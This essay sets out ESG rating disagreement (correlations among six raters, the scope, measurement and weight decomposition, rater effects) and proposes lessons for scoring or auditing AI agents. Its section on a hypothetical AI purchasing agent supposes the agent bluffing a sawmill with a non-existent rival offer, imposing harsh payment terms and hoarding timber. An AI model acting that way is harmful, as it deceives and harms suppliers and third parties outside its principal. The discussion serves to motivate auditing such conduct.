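# ESG rating disagreement and greenwashing as lessons for rating AI agents' public-interest conduct

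## ESG ratings and the idea of a socially responsible AI agent

An ESG rating is a score or grade that a specialist organisation gives a company, fund or security on environmental, social and governance matters, using a set method. Environmental matters include carbon emissions and water use. Social matters include working conditions and product safety, and governance covers how a company's board runs it, including executive pay. Investors, the main customers, use the ratings to compare companies without studying each one.

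The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), which has applied since July 2026, defines an ESG rating as an opinion, a score, or a mixture of the two that is based on an established methodology and a defined ranking system, whatever the seller calls it. The regulation uses "ESG opinion" for an assessment that directly involves an analyst and "ESG score" for one that comes from a statistical or algorithmic model without substantial analyst input. People in the market use these terms more loosely, and "ESG rating" covers both.

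The legal definition also covers two different things a rater might grade. One is how badly ESG risks such as pollution, strikes or scandals could hurt the company. The other is the company's impact on the environment and other people. Finance professionals call a rating that considers only the risk to the company "single materiality" and one that also considers impact "double materiality". If a chemical plant discharges waste into a river, a rater who looks only at risk will care about the river to the extent that fines, lawsuits or lost customers may follow. MSCI, one of the largest raters and a seller of stock indexes and investment data, rates the risk to the company, and has stated that its ratings "are not a general measure of corporate 'goodness'". *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products* (Pfaff and Utermarck, 2026) quotes that statement and adds that a very good rating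 does not necessarily mean that a company has a positive effect on society.

### Who makes the ratings and what they decide

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) dates the first ESG rating agency, Eiris, to 1983. Eiris and its first competitors served a small, specialised group of customers that included faith-based organisations. As sustainable investing grew, large financial data companies bought the early agencies. MSCI took over the American rater KLD in 2010, and in 2019 Moody's bought Vigeo-Eiris and S&P Global bought RobecoSAM.

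In October 2025, Pfaff and Utermarck of the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, surveyed fourteen large investors that together manage about $28 trillion. Eleven used ratings or scores from outside raters, and thirteen bought something from MSCI. Each investor subscribed to about six providers on average, whereas users of credit ratings typically rely on two or three agencies. The sample is small and consists mostly of very large asset managers, so six is probably high for the market as a whole. Nearly all of the investors also build their own scores or ratings, mostly from data they buy.

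Investors usually pay for the ratings, although the European Union also recognises a second business model, in which companies pay for ratings of themselves.

The ratings affect where money goes. Eight of the fourteen investors used outside ratings to comply with their mandates, which are clients' instructions on what a manager may hold. MSCI (2026) uses its ESG ratings and data in building its indexes. An ESG index typically includes companies that score above some threshold and adjusts their weights by score, so funds that track the index have to buy and sell accordingly. Funds themselves carry ratings calculated from the companies they hold, so a manager who wants a better fund rating has to change the holdings (*Fund Competition under Conflicting ESG Rating Methodologies*, 2026). Some loans have an interest rate that falls when the borrower's ESG rating improves. Companies also consult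 ratings when they choose suppliers.

ESG ratings are also used to set executive pay, because a board that wants to reward its chief executive for ESG performance needs a number to put in the contract. Berg and colleagues warn that a chief executive whose pay depends on one rating may focus on improving that rating and neglect everything it leaves out.

### How a rater builds a rating

ESG raters usually start with data from annual reports, sustainability reports, government and academic data sets, and press coverage. S&P Global also sends companies a long questionnaire. When a company publishes nothing on a subject, raters may use estimates, proxies or figures for its sector.

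The rater turns the raw data into indicators, which are single measured items such as staff turnover or the number of labour lawsuits. In February 2026 MSCI presented a worked example, with made-up values, for privacy and data security at an American consumer electronics company. It has ten indicators, each scored up to 10, including how often the company audits its information security, how much of its staff it trains, and what it does about data breaches. Six indicators are weighted 11.7% each and the other four 7.5% each. The company scores 10 on eight indicators and 5 on the other two, for a weighted average of about 9.0. MSCI then deducts 1.3 points for controversies, which leaves 7.7.

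Most of the ten indicators record measures the company has put in place, such as a policy, a certificate or a training programme. What happened to customers' data affects the score mainly through the deduction.

A category is a group of indicators about the same attribute. MSCI calls its categories "key issues", and they include privacy and supply-chain labour standards. Raters use different categories, so to compare six raters, Berg and colleagues had to sort 709 indicators into 64 categories of their own, including water, lobbying and electromagnetic fields. MSCI also gives each company an exposure score for a key issue, because the same privacy policy matters more at a firm that holds a lot of personal data.

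Next the rater decides how much each category counts. For banks, MSCI gives 13% of the weight to environmental matters, 54% to social ones and 33% to governance, according to the comparison that Pfaff and Utermarck compiled. For electric utilities the split is 47%, 17% and 36%. Multiplying each category score by its weight and adding up the results gives the composite score, the single number at the top:

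R = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ

Here R is the composite score, each C is a category score, and the weights w add up to one. Real methods have more steps, but Berg and colleagues found that a simple weighted sum closely reproduces the raters' results.

MSCI finally adjusts the number relative to the company's industry and converts it into one of seven letter grades, from AAA down to CCC. The AAA band begins at about 8.57 out of 10. So a AAA for a coal-burning utility would mean that it manages its risks better than other utilities do, not that it does little harm. Other raters use different scales. Clarity AI's *ESG Rating Methodology* (2026) combines indicators into subcategories, categories and three pillars to produce a score from 1 to 100.

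At each of these steps, raters have to choose what to include, how to measure it or how much it matters, and they often give the same company quite different scores.

### The contrast with credit ratings

People often explain ESG ratings by comparing them to credit ratings, and several of the same companies sell both. Unlike an ESG rating, a credit rating is a judgement about one defined event, default, which is a borrower's failure to pay what it owes. Anyone can take the borrowers an agency graded ten years ago and compare how often the highly graded and poorly graded ones have defaulted since. If the two groups defaulted equally often, the grades had no predictive value, and a critic can show this without sharing any of the agency's opinions about finance.

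An ESG rating has no event like a default to check it against. Berg and colleagues describe ESG performance as a concept that rests on values "that are diverse and evolving", so part of what a rater sells is its interpretation of the term. They also point out that financial reporting standards have converged over about a century, while ESG reporting rules compete with one another and are often voluntary, which leaves companies wide discretion over what they publish. They use these two differences to explain why credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 99% and ESG ratings agree much less. The 99% measures only agreement, and credit rating agencies can all be wrong together, but the record of defaults would show it.

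Financial performance offers a partial test of ESG ratings. MSCI's *ESG Ratings* page reports that its top-rated companies outperformed lower-rated ones in developed markets over the 17 years to the end of 2023, chiefly because of better earnings fundamentals. This is relevant evidence for a rating that claims only to measure financial resilience, though it comes from the seller, and earnings have many causes besides good management of ESG risks. It is not evidence of how the companies treated their workers or the rivers near their plants. Some single indicators are easier to check. An inspector can measure a discharge, and court records show how many lawsuits a company faced, but no event would show that a company with a composite score of 62 should have scored 48.

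### An AI agent that buys for a firm

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as buying, negotiating, or writing and running code. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. The word "principal" comes from the law of agency. Kolt (2025) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that, under this law, a principal and an agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The word is useful even if one doubts that software can agree to anything. Kolt contrasts agents with the language models they are built on. A language model produces text on request, while an agent receives a goal, makes a plan, and uses tools such as search engines and spreadsheets to carry it out with little supervision. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent released in January 2025, ordered groceries and booked flights by clicking and typing in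 a web browser.

Suppose a maker of garden furniture hands its purchasing to an agent of this kind. The firm, as the principal, instructs the agent to keep the factory supplied with timber, steel fittings and packaging, and to spend as little as possible. The agent asks suppliers for quotes, negotiates prices and payment dates, and places the orders.

The agent's conduct matters first to the firm, which wants low prices and reliable deliveries, but it also affects others. The agent might falsely tell a small sawmill that it has a cheaper offer, or insist on paying after 120 days when the sawmill must pay wages every month. It might reserve far more of a scarce timber than the factory needs, so that rival furniture makers go without. The cheapest fittings may come from a plating works that pollutes a river, harming people who have never heard of the furniture maker. All of this could save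 the firm money, and some of it would be legal in many countries.

An agent's public-interest conduct is how its actions affect people other than its principal. This is separate from how well the agent serves its principal. Kolt asks whether AI agents can "reliably, safely, and ethically pursue the goals set for them", and most of the problems he takes from agency law, such as unequal information, the limits of an agent's authority and its loyalty, arise between agent and principal. The purchasing agent could satisfy the firm on all of these and still bluff the sawmill in every negotiation. An agent that accepted every supplier's first price would please suppliers, but the firm would be right to switch it off. A high mark for generosity to outsiders is therefore not obviously good, and somebody has to decide how much consideration the agent should give the sawmill.

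### Scores, audits and labels

Several parties could use a rating of this conduct. The furniture maker, choosing between two vendors' agents, can compare their prices but cannot see how each one behaves across a thousand negotiations. A retailer that already checks its suppliers' ESG ratings might also ask what software they use to buy. Regulators could use scores to decide which agents to inspect first. An insurer that covers the firm against claims from suppliers would want to know how likely such claims are, and the owner of the sawmill might like to know before negotiating whether the other side's agent bluffs.

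These people do not all want the same information, because the distinction between risk and impact also applies to software. The insurer cares about harm that leads to a claim, while the sawmill owner cares about harm to the sawmill even if she can't sue over it.

They might also want different products. A score places the agent on a scale, such as 72 out of 100 for its treatment of suppliers, so that agents can be compared. An audit is an independent examination of evidence against criteria set beforehand, and it ends in a finding. For example, an auditor might read the records of 500 negotiations and report that the agent cited a non-existent rival offer in eleven of them. A label, such as a "fair purchasing" badge on the vendor's website, tells people that a product meets some standard, and it usually gives only a yes or a no.

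A label may depend on an audit, on a score above some threshold, or only on the vendor's own word. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed fund categories that include one called "ESG Basics". Pfaff and Utermarck note that a fund could qualify for it with an ESG rating above the average of its investment universe, which turns a score into something close to a label. The European Union's law on ratings nonetheless separates ratings from labels and assurance. It does not cover labels that disclose no rating, and under it nobody is to treat an ESG rating as assurance that a company complies with a standard.

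Scores, audits and badges can also mislead, each in a different way. A score of 72 looks precise even when nobody has settled what counts as treating suppliers well. An audit covers only its criteria, so the auditor who counted invented offers may never have checked payment dates. A badge doesn't show its criteria, so buyers see them only if they look them up. Auditors and index-makers have already begun to examine AI systems, and vendors will have reasons to advertise the results.

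Companies and funds have been scored and labeled as socially responsible since the 1980s. Raters have disagreed, and some sellers have claimed more than they practiced. What can someone who wants to score, audit or label an AI agent as socially responsible learn from that record, when people do not agree on one measure of the public good? For the furniture maker, the questions are whether two careful raters would give its purchasing agent the same score, whether a difference would mean that one of them had made a mistake, and what the vendor could truthfully claim.

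## How far ESG raters disagree, and why: scope, measurement and weight

A researcher needs several raters' scores for the same companies in the same year to measure how far the raters disagree, and the indicators behind those scores to explain why. Berg and colleagues asked six raters for both: Sustainalytics, S&P Global, Moody's, Refinitiv, MSCI and KLD, which MSCI had kept as a separate data set.

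Berg and colleagues used ratings from 2014, the year when the most companies had ratings from all six raters. They could have used a later year if they had left out KLD, but most academic studies of ESG had relied on it. KLD publishes lists of strengths and weaknesses but no overall rating, so they followed the usual academic practice of adding up the strengths and subtracting the weaknesses. MSCI rated 9,662 companies that year and S&P Global 1,665, and 924 companies had ratings from all six. Every rater gave those 924 a higher average score than it gave its full list, so the comparison leans towards well-rated companies.

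Each rater has its own scale. Among the 924 companies, MSCI's average score was 5.18 on a scale up to 10, while Refinitiv's was 73 on a scale up to 100. To compare them, Berg and colleagues restated each score as its distance from that rater's average in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. A company at +1.5 is therefore 1.5 standard deviations above the rater's average, which puts it somewhere in the top tenth.

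### The correlations

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It is 1 when they rise together in an exact straight line, 0 when there is no such tendency, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The December 2020 working paper version of the study by Berg and colleagues gives the correlation for every pair of raters.

| | Sustainalytics | Moody's | S&P Global | Refinitiv | MSCI |
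|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLD | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Sustainalytics | | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Moody's | | | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| S&P Global | | | | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Refinitiv | | | | | 0.38 |

The fifteen pairwise correlations average 0.54. Sustainalytics, Moody's, S&P Global and Refinitiv agree with one another fairly well, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.71. Every pair that includes KLD or MSCI has a lower correlation, and the correlation between KLD and MSCI is only 0.53, although one company owns both.

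Berg and colleagues calculated the 0.99 correlation for credit ratings from data published in 1998, converting the letter grades to whole numbers, and they offer it as an illustration. Only a very large error in that calculation would close the gap with ESG ratings.

Agreement also varies by subject. The six raters' environmental scores correlate at 0.53 on average, their social scores at 0.42 and their governance scores at 0.30. But the governance scores of Moody's, S&P Global and Refinitiv correlate with one another at 0.76 to 0.79, a closer match than between any two raters' overall ESG scores. KLD's governance scores are almost uncorrelated with those of every other rater except MSCI (−0.05 to 0.02).

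Krippendorff's alpha summarises the agreement of any number of raters in one figure, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance alone would produce. Berg and colleagues obtain 0.55. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends values above 0.8 and treats 0.667 as the minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions about the thing being rated. On scores restated to a common average and spread, alpha almost equals the average correlation between raters, so the 0.55 adds no separate evidence of disagreement. It does allow a comparison with Krippendorff's thresholds, and the ESG raters fall below both.

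### What a correlation of 0.54 means

Suppose two raters' standardized scores follow a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve, with correlation r. Among companies that one rater scores x, the other rater's scores will average r times x, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

If two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.54, a company that one rater scores 1.5 standard deviations above average, well into its top tenth, has about a one in six chance of scoring below average with the other. The second rater's score for such a company averages 0.54 × 1.5 = 0.81, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.54²), or about 0.84. The second rater's average score across all companies, zero, is therefore 0.96 standard deviations below the expected score, and a normal variable falls at least that far below its average about 17% of the time.

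If scores are normally distributed, a company 1.5 standard deviations above average with one rater has about a 27% chance of scoring below average with another when the correlation between the raters is 0.38, the lowest in the table. The chance is about 7% at 0.71, the highest, and practically nil at the 0.99 of credit ratings. Real scores are not exactly normal, but the same disagreement appears in the data. Berg and colleagues plotted the other raters' scores against those of Sustainalytics, which they chose because it has the highest correlations with the rest. Some companies at +1.5 with Sustainalytics scored below zero with other raters.

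People often write these correlations as percentages, and the summary of Berg and colleagues on the journal's website gives the range as 38% to 71%. A correlation of 38% doesn't mean that two raters agree 38% of the time. Under the same normal assumption, two raters whose correlation is r put a company on the same side of average with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. That is 62% for a correlation of 0.38, 68% for 0.54 and 75% for 0.71. Two raters who tossed coins would agree 50% of the time, so the least similar raters do only 12 percentage points better than chance.

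Cifuentes, Charlin and Alfaro point out another limit of correlation in *ESG Ratings: An Industry in Need of a Major Overhaul* (2022). If one rater always grades companies two notches lower than another, the correlation between them is 1 even though they never give the same grade. Restating scores relative to each rater's own average removes this difference in harshness from the comparison. The 0.54 correlation therefore describes only how far raters disagree about which companies are better than others. Differences in harshness also affect an investor who buys nothing below a fixed grade.

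### Which companies the raters agree about

The same average correlation could come from mild disagreement about every company or strong disagreement about a few, so Berg and colleagues measured how far each company's individual scores lay from its average across the six raters. The typical distance was about half a standard deviation, and the figures for different regions and industries ranged only from 0.43 to 0.58.

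Disagreement varied much more between individual companies. All six raters gave good scores to Heineken and the Bank of Nova Scotia, middling scores to Apple and Morgan Stanley, and low scores to Intuitive Surgical, which makes surgical robots. For the 25 companies they disagreed on most, the typical distance in scores was about one standard deviation. These include Intel and GlaxoSmithKline, whose average scores were high, AT&T in the middle, and Philip Morris near the bottom.

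Many investors don't need an exact score, only a list of the best companies to buy or the worst to avoid. If the six raters had ranked the 924 companies identically, the same 184 would have been in everyone's top fifth. Only 15 were, among them BMW, Allianz, SAP and Intel. The raters agreed slightly more on the worst companies, with 23 in everyone's bottom fifth. Even when all six put a company in their top fifth, as they did with Intel, they can differ a lot over how far above the rest it stands.

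### Measurements before and after 2014

*Do Ratings of Firms Converge?* (2016), by Chatterji, Durand and colleagues, had already compared ratings from Asset4 (later Refinitiv), Calvert, the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, FTSE4Good, Innovest and KLD. According to Cifuentes and colleagues, it found correlations between −0.10 and 0.40, lower than nearly all those in the table above. Two of the six were indexes rather than graded ratings, which may partly explain the low correlations.

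Chatterji and colleagues found evidence of two causes of disagreement among ESG raters: choosing different things to measure, which they called theorization, and measuring the same things inconsistently, which they called a lack of commensurability. They could not say how much each cause contributed, because they had only a small subset of the indicators behind the ratings. The proportions matter because clearer labelling of each rating would resolve a lot of the confusion if raters mostly measure different things, but would not help much if they measure the same things differently. Berg and colleagues set out to measure the proportions with the complete indicators.

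Berg and colleagues also repeated their analysis on data from 2017. KLD has no data for that year, which leaves five raters and ten pairs. The paper's 2017 correlations for these pairs average 0.54, compared with 0.57 in 2014, so the raters agreed no more than they had three years earlier.

Cifuentes and colleagues compared ratings from MSCI, S&P Global, Sustainalytics and ISS for the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, as of January 2022. They objected to the usual method, ordinary correlation, because it assumes that the steps between grades are equal. Ratings are ordered grades, and the step from BBB to A need not equal the step from A to AA. They instead used Kendall's tau, which depends only on order. Tau is the share of company pairs that two raters order alike minus the share that they order oppositely, with an adjustment for ties.

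The average tau was about 0.16, which means that, ignoring ties, two raters put a randomly chosen pair of companies in the same order about 58% of the time. For normally distributed scores, an ordinary correlation of 0.54 would correspond to about 68%. Cifuentes and colleagues also sorted all the scores into seven grades and calculated two more measures, each with a perfect score of 100%. Reliability, which is roughly how consistently the raters judge which companies are better, was 18.3%. Agreement, which is how far they give the same grade, was 5.4%.

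Among the raters that appear in both studies, the fall in agreement since 2014 seems to come from the pairs that include Sustainalytics. MSCI and S&P Global had a correlation of 0.38 in 2014, which corresponds to a tau of 0.25 if the scores are normal, and their tau was again 0.25 in 2022. Sustainalytics and S&P Global had the equivalent of 0.47 in 2014 and 0.15 in 2022. Higher scores were better on Sustainalytics' 2014 scale, but by 2022 zero was the best score, so it had probably changed what it was rating as well as how it reported it. The samples also differ, because large American companies resemble one another more than 924 companies from around the world do, and that tends to lower any correlation.

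The very low agreement figure partly reflects differences in how generously the raters grade. MSCI put 84% of the companies in its top four grades, and ISS put 60% in its top four after the conversion to seven grades. Raters that distribute their grades so differently can't often give a company the same grade, even if they rank companies similarly. The objection about ordered grades is fair, but the method that accounts for it finds less agreement than the ordinary correlation does. In a 2025 summary of the research, Berg expects the divergence to persist because there is no single measurable outcome.

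### Putting the indicators in common categories

ESG raters can disagree because they include different categories (scope divergence), score the same category differently (measurement divergence), or give the same categories different importance (weight divergence). Telling these apart requires a common set of categories, which the raters don't have. At the top level, four of the six raters divide ESG into the usual three parts, but Refinitiv has four parts and KLD has seven. Refinitiv supplied 282 indicators and Moody's supplied 38.

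Berg and colleagues built their 64 categories from the bottom up. They listed all 709 indicators with their descriptions and interviewed the raters when a description was missing or unclear. They put each indicator in exactly one category, according to the attribute it was meant to capture, regardless of its data source. They created a new category whenever at least two indicators from different raters described an attribute that no existing category covered. The water category, for example, includes Refinitiv's indicators for water use, recycling and discharge, MSCI's indicator for the management of water stress, and a single indicator from Moody's called "Water".

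Ten of the 64 categories appear in all six ratings, including energy, health and safety, labour practices, supply chain and executive pay. Only three raters have an indicator for taxes. Over ninety indicators are used by only one rater. Refinitiv has 42 of these, nearly all economic figures such as net income growth, and MSCI has about 35, mostly its exposure scores.

Berg and colleagues averaged each rater's indicators within a category to get a category score. They entered zero where a rater had no data for a company, which assumes that missing information means poor performance. They could then compare, for example, S&P Global's water management score for a company with Refinitiv's.

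Berg and colleagues found that Sustainalytics and Refinitiv have a correlation of 0.92 on whether a company belongs to the UN Global Compact, a public list of companies that have signed up to a set of principles. Their correlation is only 0.59 on whether the same person is chief executive and chair of the board, which is normally in the annual report. The average correlation across all pairs of raters is 0.30 on health and safety, 0.10 on human rights and 0.04 on taxes. On the rights of indigenous peoples, Sustainalytics and Refinitiv have a correlation of −0.46, so a company that one of them rated well tended to do badly with the other.

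Raters generally agree less about individual categories than about the total. The average correlation between raters is 0.36 for water scores and 0.38 for energy scores, but 0.53 for the environmental scores that include both. Some of the disagreement evidently cancels out when a rater adds its categories together, since it may be strict about water and lenient about energy. Composite scores therefore make raters look more alike than their detailed judgements are.

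Raters' weighting rules are not always known exactly, so Berg and colleagues estimated them. For each rater, they used a regression to find the weights on the category scores that come closest to reproducing its actual ratings. They ruled out negative weights because no rater would intend a good score to count against a company. The fitted weights explain 79% of the variation in MSCI's ratings, 99% in KLD's, and a share in between for the other raters. Neural networks did noticeably better only for MSCI, probably because MSCI's weights differ by industry. Within single industries, a weighted sum explains well over 90% of the variation in its ratings.

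### Splitting a difference into three parts

Given category scores and weights, the difference between two raters' ratings of a company can be split exactly into three parts. For raters A and B, C_A and C_B are their scores in a category, and w_A and w_B are their weights. For the categories both raters cover, w* is a single set of weights that Berg and colleagues estimated by fitting both raters' ratings at once.

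Scope is what each rater adds through categories that the other lacks:

scope = Σ C_A w_A (categories only A has) − Σ C_B w_B (categories only B has)

Measurement is the difference between the two raters' scores in the shared categories, with the same weights for both:

measurement = Σ (C_A − C_B) w*

Weight is whatever remains. It comes from each rater's weights in the shared categories departing from the common ones:

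weight = Σ C_A (w_A − w*) − Σ C_B (w_B − w*)

Since w* appears with opposite signs in the last two expressions, it cancels in the sum of the three parts, which equals the total difference between the fitted ratings.

Berg and colleagues apply this decomposition to Barrick Gold, a Canadian mining company. In 2014 Refinitiv rated it 0.52 standard deviations above average and KLD rated it 1.10 below, a gap of about 1.6. Measurement accounts for 0.77 standard deviations of the gap, weight for 0.42 and scope for 0.41.

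The scope part of the gap arises because Refinitiv rates resource efficiency and the board of directors, where Barrick did well, and KLD does not. Refinitiv also rates taxes, which reduced that advantage. In measurement, KLD scored Barrick much lower than Refinitiv did on business ethics and executive pay, but higher on indigenous rights. The disagreement about pay alone makes up about a third of the whole gap. The raters' different weights for biodiversity and toxic spills widened the gap, while their different weights for community relations narrowed it.

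The two raters disagreed mostly about the mine owner's pay policy and business ethics, and about how much weight to give a spill. An investor who saw only their ratings might have guessed that they disagreed about mining.

### The shares across all companies

One company's gap can run in either direction, and over all 924 companies the gaps between two standardised ratings average zero. To measure the overall divergence of a pair of raters, Berg and colleagues use the variance of the gaps, which is the average of their squares. Each source's share is its covariance with the total gap, divided by the variance of the total gap:

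share of scope = Cov(scope, total gap) / Var(total gap)

and likewise for measurement and weight. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. The three shares add up to 100%, because the three parts add up to the total gap and the covariance of the total gap with itself is its variance. A source gets a large share if companies with a big gap tend to have a big contribution from that source in the same direction. If a source tends to work against the total gap, its share is negative.

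Averaged over the fifteen pairs of raters, measurement contributes 56% of the divergence, scope 38% and weight 6%. The pairs differ a great deal.

| Pair | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| Moody's and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| S&P Global and MSCI | 59% | 52% | −10% |
| Average of all fifteen pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |

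KLD and MSCI belong to the same company and probably draw on much of the same data. Their scores in the categories they share correlate at 0.69 on average, more than any other pair's, but their overall ratings correlate at only 0.53 because they differ in scope. Sustainalytics and Refinitiv both use a great many indicators and cover most of the same categories, so differences in scope explain little of their disagreement, and their weights could differ in more shared categories. Moody's and Refinitiv have similar views on what an ESG rating should include but disagree about how companies perform on it.

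MSCI has a large effect on the averages. In the five pairs that include it, scope contributes 68% on average, measurement 36% and weight −4%. In the other ten, measurement contributes 67%, scope 23% and weight 10%. The main reason is MSCI's exposure scores, which Berg and colleagues count as scope because no other rater has an equivalent. They note that these scores work in effect as company-specific weights. Counting them as weight would increase weight's share and reduce scope's. The border between the two is partly a convention, since leaving a category out has the same effect on the total as giving it a weight of zero. Berg and colleagues defend the distinction because a rater that gives a category zero weight still has the data, while one that leaves it out never collects them.

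### How well the split holds up

How much of the divergence counts as scope and how much as measurement depends on how the categories are drawn. Berg and colleagues observe that if only identical indicators could share a category, the raters would have no categories in common and all the divergence would be scope. If there were a single category called "ESG performance", all of it would be measurement. The 64 categories lie between these extremes, and some differences in scope may be counted as measurement in the broad ones. For example, supply chain is a single category, in which Sustainalytics has 21 indicators and S&P Global three, so two raters who score a company's supply chain differently may be looking at different parts of it.

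So Berg and colleagues redid the analysis with categories drawn up by someone else. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), founded in 2011 to write disclosure standards, had chosen 26 general categories after consulting investors and others. With these broader categories, measurement's share rose from 56% to 60%. The rise was in the expected direction, but small given that there were fewer than half as many categories. In the published study, measurement was also the largest source of disagreement in the 2017 data. The earlier working paper's result for that year is less clear. It reports the average size of each part, ignoring its sign, as 0.50 standard deviations for both scope and measurement and 0.31 for weight.

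A different method changes the order of the three sources. Berg and colleagues used a regression to see how well one rater's rating predicted another's, and on average it explained 34% of the variation. The explained share rose to 84% when they added variables for the second rater's extra categories, its different category scores and its different weights. Each source's contribution is the amount its variable adds to the explained share. Because the variables overlap, that amount depends on which others are already in the regression, so the best one can report is a range from the smallest gain to the largest.

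| Data and categories | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, Berg and colleagues' own categories | 0.14 to 0.35 | 0.14 to 0.35 | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| 2014, SASB categories | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.41 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| 2017, Berg and colleagues' own categories | 0.15 to 0.40 | 0.11 to 0.36 | 0.01 to 0.04 |

The figures are gains in the share of variation explained, where 1 would mean all of it. Scope explains as much as measurement in the first row, less in the second and slightly more in the third. The claim that measurement is the main source of disagreement therefore depends on the arithmetic method, and a safer conclusion is that scope and measurement are both large sources. Weight is a small source in every version.

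All of these tests use the fitted ratings, so they leave out the part of each rating that a single weighted sum can't reproduce. That part is small for most raters but about a fifth for MSCI. Some of that fifth presumably comes from industry-specific weights, so the share of MSCI's disagreement attributed to weight may be too low.

### Why agreeing on weights would change little

Differences in weight explain only 10% of the divergence between KLD's and Moody's ratings, even though the two raters emphasise different categories. KLD gives the most weight to climate risk, product safety and executive pay, while Moody's gives the most to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices.

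The arithmetic of a weighted average partly explains why differences in weights matter less than differences in measurement. If a company scores 0.8 in every category, its composite score is 0.8 under any weights that add up to one. The choice of weights affects the composite only to the extent that the company's scores vary between categories. Within one rater's scores, a company that does well in one category tends to do well in the rest, so changing the weights has less effect. This is partly because of the rater effect, in which a rater's overall view of a company influences the score it gives in each category. If KLD gives a company 0.8 for labour practices and Moody's gives it −0.3, no choice of weights will make those two numbers equal.

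Differences in weight can matter for a particular company even though their share of overall divergence is small. In the Barrick case, they contributed as much as scope. Across all the companies, they shifted ratings by 0.34 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.54 for measurement and 0.48 for scope. Weight still contributes much less to overall divergence because its shifts often ran in the opposite direction to those from scope and measurement and partly cancelled them.

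Berg and colleagues also tested how much more the raters would agree if they used the same scope and weights. They rebuilt the ratings on the SASB categories, keeping only those the raters have in common, and then gave every rater the same weights. They adjusted the resulting correlations because ratings built from fewer categories vary less across companies, which by itself lowers a correlation. Replacing the original ratings with fitted ones raised the average correlation from 0.54 to 0.57. A common scope raised it to 0.61, and adding common weights raised it to 0.63. For the company rated +1.5 by one rater, the chance that another rates it below average would fall from about 17% to about 11%.

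Scope and weight together make up 44% of the divergence, but removing both cut the average squared gap between two standardised ratings by only about a fifth. One reason is that the trimmed ratings also differed less between companies, with their variance falling to 61% of the original. The shares describe how the existing gaps break down and can't be used to predict how much agreement would follow if raters changed their methods.

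Weight divergence is the easiest of the three sources to remove, but it also has the least effect. An investor can buy the detailed data from several raters and apply one set of weights to all of them. To remove scope divergence, the investor has to drop every category that only some raters cover, such as taxes. Measurement divergence would still affect the remaining categories. According to Berg and colleagues, it contributes most to disagreement in final ratings through climate risk management, product safety, corporate governance, corruption and environmental management systems. Raters also disagree sharply in some other categories, such as environmental fines and staff turnover, but they give these so little weight that the disagreement hardly affects the final rating.

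## How raters' own habits and incentives shape their scores

If raters' measurement errors were random, averaging several raters' scores for a category would cancel most of the errors. Berg and colleagues found that some of the errors follow a pattern, because a rater's overall view of a company influences the scores it gives that company in each category. Researchers have long studied this rater effect, or halo effect, in job appraisals, where a manager who likes an employee may give her a higher score for punctuality.

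### The rater effect

Berg and colleagues pooled the six raters' scores for 924 companies in the categories that the raters share. They then regressed the scores on dummy variables, which are yes-or-no markers such as "this score is for Barrick Gold". The R² of each regression is the share of the variation in scores that the markers explain.

| Markers in the regression | Share of variation explained |
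|---|---|
| Company | 0.22 |
| Company, plus each pairing of company and rater | 0.38 |
| Company, plus each pairing of company and category | 0.47 |
| All of these | 0.62 |

The regression uses a marker for each pairing of a company with a category or a rater. The marker for Barrick and water captures the six raters' shared view of Barrick's water management, and the marker for Barrick and KLD captures KLD's general opinion of Barrick. Adding the company–rater markers to a regression that already has the others raises the share of variation in scores it explains from 0.47 to 0.62. That increase of 0.15 is the rater effect. The company alone explains 0.22, so who does the scoring matters a good deal.

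Some of the 15% is probably due to chance, because adding variables to a regression raises R² even when the variables are useless. The ten categories common to all six ratings make 55,440 scores, and the company–rater pairings add 4,620 variables. If raters had no general opinions of companies, adding that many variables would still raise R² by about 0.05, but the observed gain is nearly three times as large.

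Berg and colleagues also analyzed each rater separately with a LASSO regression, which picks out the few variables that explain the most. At S&P Global, a tenth of the categories explain 75% of the overall rating. Categories overlap least at KLD and MSCI. These results are weaker evidence of a halo, because a well-run company may really do well in most categories, and a rater may give most of the weight to a few of them.

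Berg and colleagues suggest two likely causes but don't settle between them. Raters may assign analysts to companies rather than to subjects, so that one analyst's view of a company affects all its scores. The other possible cause, which S&P Global described to them, is that some raters won't give a company a good score on an indicator if it left the matching question on their questionnaire blank, whatever its performance. A company that skips one question may well skip others, and its scores then fall together even though no analyst dislikes it. A rater could reduce the first problem by having each analyst score one subject across many companies, but that wouldn't affect the second.

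### Disclosure and disagreement

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that ESG raters agree less about companies with better disclosure. Several studies of credit ratings and earnings forecasts found the opposite. If blank answers distort scores, companies could publish more to fill them in, but that may not bring ESG raters closer to agreement.

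They collected ratings from MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters (whose ratings business later became Refinitiv) for 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016. The sample had 30,700 company-years, each with at least two ratings on a scale of 0 to 100. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of a company's ratings in a year, which averaged 12.3 points. They measured disclosure with Bloomberg's score for how much ESG data a company publishes. When a company's disclosure score rose by one standard deviation, about 15 points, disagreement rose by 1.41 points, or 11% of the average.

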